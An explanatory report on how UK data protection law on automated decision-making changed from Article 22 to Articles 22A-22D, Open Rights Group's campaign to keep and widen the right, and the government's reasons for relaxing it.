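# Open Rights Group's case for safeguards against automated decisions in UK law

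## What UK law said about automated decisions, and what changed in 2026

Automated decision-making means using a computer to process data and reach a decision about a person, with or without artificial intelligence (AI). A lender may use a scoring model to refuse a loan, or a platform may use fraud software to cut off a driver who gets work through it. UK data protection law has a special rule for such decisions when the consequences are serious and no person was meaningfully involved. The rule is in the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Until February 2026, Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to these decisions. Parliament has since replaced that right with Articles 22A to 22D, which let organisations make most of these decisions if they put safeguards in place.

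Open Rights Group (ORG), a UK digital rights organisation founded in 2005, campaigned to keep the old right and widen it. It has continued to campaign on AI since the law changed. In September 2026 it asked ministers to regulate government AI systems (*ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*), and on 1 December it published a *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* to the Prime Minister.

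### Article 22

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces legal limits on automated decisions to a 1978 French statute, which barred courts from judging human behaviour based only on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive made this a general right, and the GDPR, which applied from May 2018, kept it in Article 22.

The right appeared in the UK text under the heading *Right to object and automated individual decision-making*. It covered decisions "based solely on automated processing" that had a legal effect on a person or affected them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a state benefit has a legal effect. Refusing an online credit application is the standard example of a similarly significant effect. Both kinds are called "significant decisions" here.

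The right fell away in three cases:

- The decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used.
- Domestic law required or authorised the decision and laid down suitable protections.
- The person had given explicit consent.

An organisation relying on contract or consent still had to provide minimum safeguards. The person could have a human reconsider the decision ("human intervention"), put their own point of view, and contest the outcome. The Data Protection Act 2018 set separate safeguards for decisions that rested on legal authority. Stricter rules applied to special category data, which the law treats as sensitive, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. Solely automated significant decisions could use such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of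 substantial public interest.

Article 22 was worded as a right, but Rijo recounts that the EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines of 2017, treated it as a prohibition that bound organisations even if the people affected did not invoke it. The authorities also held that human involvement took a decision outside the article only if it was more than "a token review", so decisions were still covered if an employee approved every score without reading it.

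### From the 2021 consultation to the 2025 Act

In September 2021 the government opened a consultation on data protection after Brexit, *Data: a new direction*. One question, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Removing the right to human review*, was about a proposal from the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, a small group of Conservative MPs whom the Prime Minister had asked for ideas. The Taskforce wanted to remove Article 22 and allow solely automated decisions wherever an organisation had an ordinary legal ground for using the data. The government was still gathering evidence and had not adopted the idea. ORG opposed it, mainly because individuals would have to police systems they could not see or control.

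The legislation that followed was milder than the Taskforce's proposal. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which ministers introduced in 2022 and revised in 2023, would have replaced Article 22 with looser rules and safeguards, but it did not pass before the 2024 general election. The new Labour government introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill in October 2024 and kept much of the scheme in clause 80, arguing that Article 22 held back useful automation.

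That bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and clause 80 became section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* ("the 2025 Act"). The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. They are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, so Article 22 still governs a decision made on 4 February.

### Articles 22A to 22D

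The replacement text, *Automated individual decision-making*, begins with definitions in Article 22A. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. That phrase is new to the statute, although regulators had long read "solely" that way. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The definition of a significant decision is much the same as before.

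The general right has gone, and Article 22B keeps only two restrictions from the old prohibition. One leaves the law on special category (sensitive) data roughly as it was. An organisation may base a solely automated significant decision on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

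The other restriction, in Article 22B, bars organisations from relying on "recognised legitimate interests" for solely automated significant decisions. Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis from the short list in Article 6 of the UK GDPR. One flexible and widely used basis is "legitimate interests", which requires an organisation to weigh its purpose against the effect on the people concerned. The 2025 Act added recognised legitimate interests, a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes that need no such weighing. A firm that automates its fraud screening can still rely on ordinary legitimate interests, but it must weigh its purpose against the effect on people.

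Article 22C requires the controller to have four safeguards in place for every solely automated significant decision. The controller must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations about it, obtain human review and contest it. Article 22 had listed the last three as minimum safeguards. It had not listed a duty to inform people about decisions already taken, though other articles of the UK GDPR required organisations to disclose that they used automated decision-making and to explain the logic involved.

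Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations if both Houses of Parliament approve them. The regulations may add safeguards, impose further requirements, or specify that a given measure is not good enough, but they may not amend Article 22C itself. They may also either widen or narrow the range of decisions covered, by declaring that a class of cases does or does not have meaningful human involvement, or that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. Declaring that a type of decision lacks such an effect would remove it from the safeguards' scope without changing the safeguards, unless the decision also had a legal effect.

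The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the overall change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Section 80 also rewrote the separate rules for the police and the intelligence services.

### A rejected tenant under the old law and the new

Suppose a letting agent uses a program to screen applicants for a flat. The program uses rental history, payment records and a credit score, but no special category data. It rejects one applicant, and nobody at the agency looks at the file.

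This is very probably a significant decision. The ICO lists access to housing among the matters to consider in judging significance. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, gives a lettings platform that scores would-be tenants as an example of a "decision". ("ADM" is the ICO's abbreviation for solely automated significant decisions.) The ICO also says that an organisation that cannot tell which people will suffer serious effects should apply the safeguards to everyone, which answers an agent who argues that losing one flat among many is a small matter.

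Under Article 22, the agent needed both a lawful basis for using the data and one of the three exceptions. The exception for decisions authorised by law did not cover an agent scoring applicants for commercial reasons. Consent had to be a free choice, so the agent would have had to offer applicants who declined the program another route, such as assessment by a person. To use the contract exception, the agent had to show that an automated decision was necessary for entering into the tenancy. That would have been hard to show with only a dozen applications, because a person could have read them. If no exception applied, the agent could not reject anyone unless a person took a real part in the decision.

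Since 5 February 2026 the letting agent no longer needs an exception, only a lawful basis, and the ICO's draft chapter *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) indicates that this would be legitimate interests. In the ICO's example, an employer wants to shortlist job applicants by machine. It cannot rely on contract, because it will never have a contract with most of the applicants, and consent is doubtful because the employer holds power over them, so it turns to legitimate interests. A letting agent with many applicants for one flat is in much the same position, and even the successful applicant's tenancy will often be with the landlord, not the agent.

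To rely on legitimate interests the agent must, before using the program, be able to show three things:

- a legitimate purpose, such as finding a tenant who will pay the rent;
- that automated screening is necessary for that purpose, in the sense that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve it;
- that the benefit outweighs the effect on applicants, given how detailed the profiling is and what the agent has done about errors and bias.

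The agent must also tell applicants about the automated decision-making and have the four safeguards ready. If the risk to people is likely to be high, it must also carry out a data protection impact assessment.

It is hard to tell from the draft how strict the necessity test will be. The ICO writes that greater speed and consistency are not enough on their own to make automation necessary. But the employer in its example concludes that automation is reasonable because sifting a high volume of applications manually would take significant time and resources, and a machine would treat applicants consistently. A busy letting agent could make almost the same argument. The argument would have been weaker under Article 22, which required the automated decision itself to be necessary for the contract.

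On paper, a rejected applicant can now ask for more than before. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the agent must explain the particular decision, not just repeat a general privacy notice. The explanation should cover which factors counted, whether profiling was involved and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. An applicant who learns that the rejection was due to an unpaid bill can reply that the bill belonged to a previous occupant. The applicant can then have the case reviewed by someone with the training and authority to reverse the decision, who should consider the new evidence as well as the original data. Because the agent relies on legitimate interests, the applicant may also object to the processing under Article 21, and the agent must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds to continue.

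The time allowed for a response weakens all of these safeguards. The agent must respond without undue delay and within one month, or three months for a complex request. Nothing in Article 22C obliges the agent to hold the flat in the meantime, so an applicant may win the argument after somebody else has moved in. Human review under the old exceptions could also come too late, but an applicant could then also argue that the agent should not have automated the decision at all. Applicants can now make that argument only indirectly, by claiming that the agent lacked a lawful basis.

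Many agents buy a score from a screening company, so it can be unclear who made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord receiving it "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo reports. Because the ruling came after Brexit, it does not bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

### Meaningful human involvement and the ICO's draft guidance

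None of the four safeguards applies if a person at the agency was meaningfully involved in the rejection. The decision would then be partly automated, so Articles 22A to 22D would not cover it, and the applicant would have only the general rights of data protection law. The safeguards therefore depend on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which the 2025 Act leaves largely unexplained. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

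In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO tries to settle what counts as meaningful human involvement. It says the person involved should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. This applies to each decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person it affects, which distinguishes it from human review. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count.

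In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and the HR manager reviews the record before deciding to issue a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful. A bank makes solely automated decisions if an algorithm raises credit limits and a person looks only when a customer complains. By the same standard, a lettings negotiator who sees a red flag on the screen and clicks "reject" is not meaningfully involved, but one who opens the file, knows where the program tends to go wrong and is free to overrule it probably is.

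ICO guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it regards as good practice. It uses "must" for the rule on timing and "should" for the criteria about authority, training and attention to the data. An organisation that fell short on one of those criteria could argue that it had still complied with the law, and the guidance does not bind a court.

The guidance is also still a draft. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and its list of guidance in development dates the final version "Winter 2026". On 30 September the Information Commission, a new body with a board, took over the regulator's functions, as the government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission still uses the initials ICO in its publications. One of these, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), described the guidance on AI and automated decisions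 as "forthcoming" on 13 November, and no final version had appeared by early December.

A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making is due to follow, and the ICO will have to take it into account when enforcing the law. The ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in the autumn, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). Its previous guidance, written for the repealed Article 22, remains available as a PDF until the new text is final.

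## Why Open Rights Group wanted the right kept and widened

From the 2021 consultation until Parliament passed the 2025 Act, Open Rights Group (ORG) made much the same argument about who has to act when a machine makes a serious decision about someone. ORG wrote in its consultation guidance that the fairness of an automated system depends on the organisation that runs it. Without Article 22, ORG argued, people would have to "actively monitor and scrutinise life-changing decisions" made by systems they could not control or understand.

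Suppose a lender's program misreads address records and wrongly refuses a thousand people. Under a rule that forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, the lender has to justify the automation before it refuses anyone, and applicants don't have to do anything. Under a right of challenge, the lender can start sooner, but each wrong refusal stands unless the applicant suspects a mistake, asks about it and argues the point. Applicants see only their own result, while the lender holds the data, knows how the program works and can look for errors across all the cases.

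The old law also let organisations that relied on consent or contract automate decisions and leave people to complain afterwards. Those people had rights to human review and to contest the outcome, much like the rights that exist now. The new law still leaves some of the burden on organisations, since one that relies on legitimate interests must weigh its purpose against the effect on people before it starts. ORG's argument is strongest for someone like the rejected tenant, because the letting agent no longer needs an exception to automate the decision, and before February 2026 it probably would not have had one.

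ORG made its case to Parliament in two briefings by Mariano delli Santi, its legal and policy officer. *Data Use and Access Bill*, written for the House of Lords in November 2024, recommended dropping clause 80 and extending Article 22 instead. *The Data Use and Access Bill* (delli Santi, 2025), written for the House of Commons three months later, repeated these recommendations almost word for word and added new figures on the ICO's enforcement record.

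To show that Article 22 worked, delli Santi cited the EU ruling on credit scores and a case that Uber and Ola drivers won at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal over dismissals and pay deductions. In 2021 Open Rights Group had also written that Norway's data protection authority used Article 22 to order the correction of pupils' grades, but it cited an announcement that the authority intended to do so. Most of these examples come from abroad. They also show people getting help after the harm, when Article 22 was already in force. The drivers had to go to court, and they had the support of a union and a campaign group.

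### Human review and partly automated decisions

ORG wanted Article 22 widened as well as kept. The article applied only to solely automated decisions, and delli Santi wanted it to cover partly automated ones too, in which a person acts on a system's score, flag or recommendation. An official may have the authority to ignore a fraud flag but lack the time or information to question it. The briefings cite fraud algorithms at the Department for Work and Pensions and recruitment software that scores applicants, both of which can leave the last step to a member of staff.

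According to delli Santi, the regulator, the ICO, recommended the extension in paragraph 34 of its response to the 2021 consultation, when the government was considering whether to abolish the right. Parliament did not adopt the recommendation, and Articles 22A to 22D are limited to solely automated decisions, as Article 22 was.

One of ORG's best-known examples supports widening the right but not keeping Article 22. Its press release *Letter to Peter Kyle* listed the Post Office Horizon scandal beside Uber's dismissals and the 2020 A-level grades. Horizon, the accounting system in Post Office branches, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran the branches. Post Office staff and lawyers chose to prosecute, and courts convicted, so these were not the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. Most of the prosecutions also came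 before the GDPR applied in 2018. Horizon shows that people can do great harm by trusting a computer's output, which is a reason to regulate decisions that people take with a computer's help.

Neither briefing deals with a difficulty in this demand. Article 22 was a prohibition with three exceptions, so if it covered every partly automated decision, a bank manager who read an applicant's whole file, including a credit score, would need explicit consent, legal authority or a contract that made using the score necessary. ORG did not say how much influence a system must have before the rule applies. It could have used the test from the EU credit-scoring case, which asks whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It could also have asked for a narrower change that extended the safeguards, but not the prohibition, to partly automated decisions. An applicant could then demand an explanation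 and a review even if a manager had signed the refusal.

### Explanations and access to data

Delli Santi also opposed clauses 77 and 78 of the bill, because people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know how an organisation reached it. Clause 77 excused an organisation from giving people some notices about how it would use their data if doing so would take "disproportionate effort". Under clause 78, people who made a subject access request, which asks an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, could get only what a "reasonable and proportionate search" would find.

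Open Rights Group objected to clause 78 because it would give organisations an incentive to keep poor records. If the duty to search depends on how difficult the search is, an organisation with chaotic records has to hand over less than a tidy one. Delli Santi thought AI would make this worse, because developers build systems that make personal data hard to retrieve. The briefing attributes this to cost-cutting and says there are no technical limits. That is too sweeping, since even the developers of large neural networks often cannot trace how a particular output arose.

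Both clauses became law, as sections 77 and 78. Section 77 is narrower than ORG's summary suggests, because its new exemption covers only the reuse of data for research, archiving or statistics. Courts had also accepted before the Act that a search need only be proportionate, so the right of access was not as "unconditional" as delli Santi wrote. But the incentive delli Santi described is real, and it matters most for partly automated decisions. Article 22C lets people ask for information about a refusal only when a machine alone made it, so for someone refused by a manager who relied on a score, a subject access request may be the only way to see the score.

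### Contesting a decision

On 6 December 2024 ORG and 18 other organisations, with more than thirty academics, trade unionists and others, wrote to Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. They accepted that AI had benefits but objected that people would be "forced to prove their innocence when machines get it wrong" (Open Rights Group, 2024). Article 22C does not formally place the burden of proof on anyone, but in practice the person affected has to start the challenge and give a reason to doubt the result, and the organisation that made the decision runs the review.

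The signatories' main example was the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of Covid. According to ORG, 40% of the grades were lower than expected. The government withdrew the grades when it faced a legal challenge. The signatories wrote that an individual could challenge such a decision under Article 22, but that it "would not be open to challenge under the changes proposed".

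That claim was wrong as written. If the grades were solely automated decisions, Article 22C would now give each student all four safeguards, including the right to contest the grade. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* lists representations, human intervention and challenge among the conditions in the bill as drafted, so Parliament did not add these rights later to meet the criticism. ORG's press release also linked to a petition to protect the right to "request a human review", a right the bill kept.

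The signatories' argument would have been stronger if they had written about challenges to the whole grading scheme. Under Article 22, students could argue that no exception applied, so the exam authorities could not lawfully grade anyone this way. Now they would have to show that the authorities lacked a lawful basis or had broken another law, such as discrimination law. Otherwise each student would have to contest their own grade, and the review might take a month while universities filled their places. Either version of the law might not have applied, however, because the algorithm used teachers' rankings of their pupils. No court decided this, because the government backed down first.

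### Redress and the ICO's record

A right to contest a decision does little good if an organisation can safely ignore it. Most people cannot afford to sue, so they depend on the regulator, the ICO, which ORG argued seldom acts. In support, delli Santi reported that the ICO took "regulatory action" in one of the 25,582 data protection complaints lodged in 2024, or about 0.004%. The figure came from a freedom of information request, and the ICO's *IC-353505-C3D8* (2025) confirms that the regulator disclosed the outcomes of 2024 complaints on 23 January 2025.

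Other official figures give a different total. The minister Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, answering a question in the House of Lords, said there were 41,271 complaints in 2024, as Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection* (2025) records. The regulator's figures for the 2024–25 financial year, which overlaps with most of 2024, are close to hers, as SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25* shows.

| Period | Complaints | Formal action | Source |
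|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | over 40,000 | no GDPR enforcement notices; four GDPR fines, £633,000 in total | delli Santi |
| 2024 | 25,582 | "regulatory action" on one complaint | delli Santi |
| 2024 | 41,271 | two GDPR fines, £757,500 in total | Parallel Parliament |
| 2024–25 | 42,315 | two UK GDPR fines, £3,826,320 in total; reprimands in nine cases | SCL |

The reason for the gap between the two totals for 2024 is unclear, but the lower one may include only complaints whose outcome the ICO had recorded by January 2025. Delli Santi's statement in the briefing's summary that the ICO "acted upon only one complaint" is also misleading, because in 2024–25 the ICO issued 36,196 complaint decisions that offered advice or recommendations to improve how organisations handle data. However, advice does not force an organisation to reverse a decision, and every set of figures shows that formal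 sanctions are rare. None of the sets separates out complaints about automated decisions, so they cannot show how the ICO treats those.

Open Rights Group's *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (2024) attributes the problem to a "culture of enforcement caution". The causes it lists include defeats in court, too much emphasis on "assurance" work, the difficulty of new technologies, and a statutory duty to consider economic growth. ORG wanted Parliament to make enforcement the regulator's main duty. It also wanted a select committee of MPs, instead of ministers, to control the regulator's budget and appointments, or at least to be able to veto appointments.

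Two more of ORG's proposals would have helped complainants directly. A tribunal can order the regulator to deal with a neglected complaint, and ORG wanted it also to be able to judge whether the regulator's response was appropriate. ORG also asked the government to implement Article 80(2) of the UK GDPR in full, so that non-profit bodies could bring complaints on behalf of the people affected. This would have partly addressed ORG's main objection to the new law, because a charity that found a fault in a lender's program could have complained for all thousand applicants, including those who never suspected a mistake.

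### Ministers' power to change the rules

Clause 80 also gave the Secretary of State power to adjust the rules by regulations. On the day the government published the bill, Open Rights Group's press release *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public from AI harms* described this as a right to "outright exempt" automated systems from safeguards, whatever the risk to the public. In the briefings, delli Santi wrote that ministers could remove safeguards as well as add them.

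ORG was wrong that ministers can remove the safeguards, because under the Act as passed, regulations made under Article 22D cannot amend Article 22C. But it was right that ministers can exempt some decisions, because they can widen or narrow the range of decisions that the safeguards cover. For example, if regulations declared that an official's brief approval of a computer's ranking was meaningful human involvement, the safeguards would not apply to any decision in that class, even if the official never disagreed with the computer.

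Both Houses would have to approve such regulations, but this did not reassure delli Santi, who quoted the Hansard Society, a parliamentary research body, as saying that the Commons had not rejected a statutory instrument since 1979. According to the briefing, the previous government had defended these powers as a way to intervene if it disagreed with how courts interpreted the law. ORG objected that a government could then use regulations to escape a court defeat. If Parliament did grant such powers, ORG wanted it to allow only exemptions that were limited, proportionate and properly safeguarded, and to let courts strike down any that were not.

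### The campaign for an AI bill in 2026

Once the new rules were in force, ORG began to ask for something broader than an individual right. In August 2026 it published a policy paper by a human rights scholar, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, who argued that individual members of the public should not bear the onus of recognising and challenging harmful systems. This was ORG's argument of 2021, but the remedy had changed. The paper has eight proposals, all of which put duties on the state and its suppliers:

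- Public bodies would assess a system's effect on equality, data protection and human rights before using it.
- They would get authorisation for a specified use, and need it again before using the system for something else.
- Approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights would expire after a set time.
- Systems in use would undergo periodic audits.
- Public bodies would have to report incidents.
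- Procurement rules would stop departments becoming dependent on one supplier.
- The public sector would develop open-source alternatives.
- An independent authority with enforcement powers, answerable to Parliament, would oversee all this.

These duties would apply whether or not a person had signed off a decision, which avoids having to define meaningful human involvement. But they would cover only the public sector's use of AI. In a foreword to the paper, the Labour MP Allison Gardner wrote that audits would help prevent another Horizon or another set of algorithmic A-level results. Horizon was accounting software, however, and the A-level model was a statistical formula, so an AI law might not have covered either, depending on how it defined AI.

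In September ORG was also collecting signatures for *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, a petition asking the new Prime Minister to ban AI that is claimed to predict crime and AI that makes decisions about asylum, immigration, welfare, policing or access to essential public services. For other uses, it asks for transparency and the power to challenge automated decisions. The bans go well beyond Article 22, under which Parliament could authorise automated decisions on benefits if it also provided safeguards. The petition does not make clear whether a system that only advises an official would count as making a decision.

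The campaign gained support in Parliament on 14 September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). After taking more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions, the committee found that people often do not know that AI is affecting them, which supports ORG's view that a right to complain is not enough. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Both developers and the organisations that use their systems would have legal duties, and high-risk systems would need approval in advance. The 20 recommendations described in Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (2026) include a duty to tell people when a system with significant effects is in use and to explain what it is for.

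The committee wanted stronger and clearer UK GDPR rules on automated decisions. According to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), it concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The ICO takes the same view in its draft guidance. ORG had gone further, asking for protection even where a person really had taken part in the decision.

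The government had two months, until 14 November, to reply to the committee, but had still not published a response by early December. Privacy International wrote in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments". In the joint letter published on 1 December, Open Rights Group and nine other signatories, including Privacy International, pressed the Prime Minister for an AI bill with duties at every stage from development to use, outright bans, an independent regulator and no exemptions that would weaken people's rights. They also asked the UK to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which it has signed. The letter does not mention Article 22 or the provisions that replaced it.

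## Why the government relaxed the rule, and how Open Rights Group replied

The government mainly objected to Article 22 because organisations could not tell when it applied. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was in charge of the bill, wrote in its impact assessment, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), that it was unclear how a person invoked the right, what counted as a significant effect, and which decisions were "solely" automated. DSIT concluded that Article 22 was "rarely applied or considered in the way it was intended to be". It also thought that uncertainty about data law in general made some firms more cautious than necessary.

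Under Article 22, an insurer that wanted a program to settle small claims had to judge whether refusing an £80 claim affected someone significantly, whether a clerk's quick look took the decision outside the article, and whether automation was "necessary" for the insurance contract. It broke the law if it judged wrongly, so a cautious insurer would keep the clerk and its customers would wait longer. The new law lets the insurer automate these claims if customers can get an explanation and have a person look again. Ministers thought these safeguards protected people well enough without a general prohibition.

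DSIT's complaints that organisations rarely applied the rule and that it held them back are in some tension, because a rarely applied rule cannot have held many organisations back. Both could still be true of different firms, if some avoided automation out of caution and others carelessly ignored the rule.

techUK, the trade body for the UK technology industry, supported clause 80. In its brief on the bill, techUK argued that most automated decisions are low-risk, and gave the examples of personalised services, faster logins and initial credit checks. It expected automation to make services quicker and more consistent, and it cited an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that fraud-detection models could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31. It accepted that people needed a right to human review of significant decisions. It also quoted the ICO, which had said that the bill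 "strikes a good balance", although in 2021 the ICO had recommended extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions.

Most of techUK's examples do not show that Article 22 was an obstacle. Faster logins and software that sorts letters for the US Department of Veterans Affairs have no legal or similarly significant effect, so the article never covered them. The DWP was already using fraud models under the old law, and it describes human involvement as one of the models' main safeguards. The initial credit check is a better example, since refusing someone credit can be a significant decision.

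### The estimated benefits

DSIT estimated that the whole Act would bring a net benefit of £10.6 billion over ten years, within a range of £3.2 billion to £20.1 billion. Very little of this seems to depend on Article 22. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the government's impact assessments, reviewed an earlier estimate of just under £10 billion and found that most of it came from digital identity services. A digital map of underground pipes and cables accounted for about £189 million of the £208.5 million a year that businesses were expected to save directly.

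The committee rated the assessment fit for purpose, but the rating covered only its estimate of direct costs to business and its analysis of small firms. The committee also asked for more discussion of the trade-off between looser requirements and privacy. When the government published the bill, Open Rights Group responded to the talk of billions by asking "at what cost to the privacy, security and dignity of the British public?" It could also have pointed out that most of the billions were unrelated to automated decisions.

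The assessment's one example of a rule that deterred automation comes from the separate regime for the police. Forces had to notify people of certain solely automated decisions. Because this could alert a suspect, they sometimes chose not to use such systems. If notifying the suspect would cause harm, such as obstructing an investigation, the Act lets forces have a person review the decision afterwards instead. The Home Office's central estimate was that these reviews would cost only about £36,000 over ten years.

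### Would looser rules spread AI?

According to delli Santi, the government told a ministerial roundtable that removing the prohibition would help AI spread. Delli Santi replied that it would spread unsafe AI, because organisations would have less reason to invest in safety when the people affected would bear the consequences of mistakes. Over time, delli Santi argued, the public would lose trust in the technology, which would slow adoption.

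The ICO's draft impact assessment of March 2026 includes evidence relevant to both claims. In one survey, 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. In another, 37% of business leaders had no plans to use AI at work, largely because the rules were unclear. These figures support the government's view that uncertainty deters firms, but they concern AI in general, not Article 22. They also support clarifying the rules more than relaxing them.

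91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, which supports ORG's case. But concern does not necessarily slow adoption. Someone who dislikes automated lending may still apply for a loan, especially if every lender uses similar software.

Only 1% of UK businesses that handled digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, though 10% of large firms did. The ICO thinks the total is low partly because many firms keep a person involved and describe their systems as "decision support". The government could argue that Article 22 forced firms to keep that person, while ORG could argue that firms were adopting automation anyway, with a useful check in place. The survey behind these figures does not settle this, and because it came before the new rules took effect, it cannot show whether they have increased adoption or reduced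 trust. DSIT plans to review the Act's effects within five years.

### Are the new articles clearer?

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who introduced the bill in the Lords, said in November 2024 that Article 22C would set out the existing safeguards "much more clearly". Delli Santi answered that the new articles provided no additional safeguard or clarity. The main differences are these:

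| | Before 5 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to automate | Only with explicit consent, for a contract that required it, or with legal authority | Generally allowed, with restrictions for special category data and recognised legitimate interests |
| Information | General information about the automation and its logic; notice of the particular decision only if it rested on legal authority | The same general information, plus information about every decision |
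| Representations | Consent and contract cases | All cases |
| Human review | Consent and contract cases, with a similar right to reconsideration in legal authority cases | All cases |
| Contesting the decision | Consent and contract cases | All cases |
| Test of human involvement | "Solely" automated, as explained in guidance | "No meaningful human involvement", written into the law |

Delli Santi was wrong to say that nothing was added. The duty to give information about each decision is wider than before, and the test of meaningful human involvement is now in statute. But the extension to "all cases" is a smaller gain than it appears, because Article 22 did not allow many of the decisions it adds.

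Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in written evidence to the Commons committee on the bill that Article 22C does not state when an organisation must tell someone about a decision, or that the explanation must be specific to that person. The charity feared that organisations would put only general information in an obscure privacy notice. The Act repealed earlier rules, covering decisions made under legal authority, that were clearer about notification. The ICO's draft guidance now calls for an explanation of the particular decision, but Parliament could have put that in the Act.

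The new law removes only one of DSIT's three doubts. It abolishes the general right against automated decisions, so people no longer need to know how to invoke it. The test of a "similarly significant" effect is much the same, and "meaningful" is as open to argument as "solely" was. In its March 2026 assessment, the ICO expected uncertainty about human involvement, the scope of the rules and the safeguards to persist unless it issued new guidance.

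DSIT was probably right, however, that organisations had often neglected the old law. Lord Kamall, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that a banking app had rejected his application for an account with a message that the bank did not legally have to explain why (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*). If a machine alone made that decision, Article 22 gave Kamall the right to contest it and to have a person reconsider it. Clearer drafting could have helped applicants like him, and Parliament could have provided it without lifting the general prohibition.

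### Can people still opt out?

Delli Santi also reported that the government had argued people could still opt out of automated decisions by using Article 21 of the UK GDPR, the right to object to the use of their data. Open Rights Group replied in its briefing that an organisation can override an objection on the basis of its own interests, whereas the right in Article 22 was "unconditional".

That word does not fit Article 22, which had three exceptions. Only the consent exception left the choice entirely to the individual. A claimant could not refuse an automated benefits decision that Parliament had authorised, and a customer could not veto automation that was necessary for a contract. Delli Santi acknowledged the exceptions in the same briefing, which describes Article 22 as "not an absolute prohibition". The right was unconditional only when no exception applied. The person then did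 not have to give a reason, and the organisation could not proceed by arguing that its own interests mattered more.

Article 21 is weaker because it covers processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, but not processing based on a contract. The person must also object on grounds relating to their own situation. The organisation then has to demonstrate compelling grounds for continuing, so Delli Santi was wrong to write that individuals must prove that their objection prevails.

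A successful objection may not get the person what they want either. A job applicant who objects to automated screening wants a recruiter to read the application. Article 21 can require the employer to stop processing the applicant's data, but it does not require the employer to have a person consider the application. ORG was therefore correct that the right to object does not replace Article 22, although ORG overstated what Article 22 had offered.

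### The amendments that ministers refused

Several peers criticised clause 80 in Grand Committee in December 2024. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, called the weakening of Article 22 a "retrograde step". Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, supported an amendment to stop organisations avoiding the rules by adding trivial human involvement. Baroness Jones defended the clause as an attempt to ensure meaningful human involvement, so that machines were not deciding people's futures. Public Law Project disagreed because the clause, while defining human involvement more clearly, also let organisations make most significant decisions without any.

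Peers returned to the clause at report stage on 21 January 2025, when Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, replied for the government. The debate, published by Parallel Parliament, covered several amendments:

- **Mostly automated decisions.** Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the safeguards to cover "predominantly" automated decisions as well as solely automated ones. Vallance said this would create uncertainty about when they applied and might deter organisations from using beneficial systems.
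- **A definition of meaningful human involvement.** Clement-Jones also wanted the Secretary of State to produce a definition with the ICO, or explain why none was needed. Vallance said that the answer depended on context, and that ICO guidance and, if necessary, regulations could deal with it.
- **Qualified reviewers.** Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, wanted reviewers to have enough competence and authority to change a decision. Vallance agreed with the aim but said that ICO guidance already covered it.
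- **Openness in the public sector.** Clement-Jones and Baroness Freeman of Steventon, a crossbencher, wanted public bodies to publish details of their systems, including how well they worked. Vallance pointed to the government's existing transparency records and a planned testing service.

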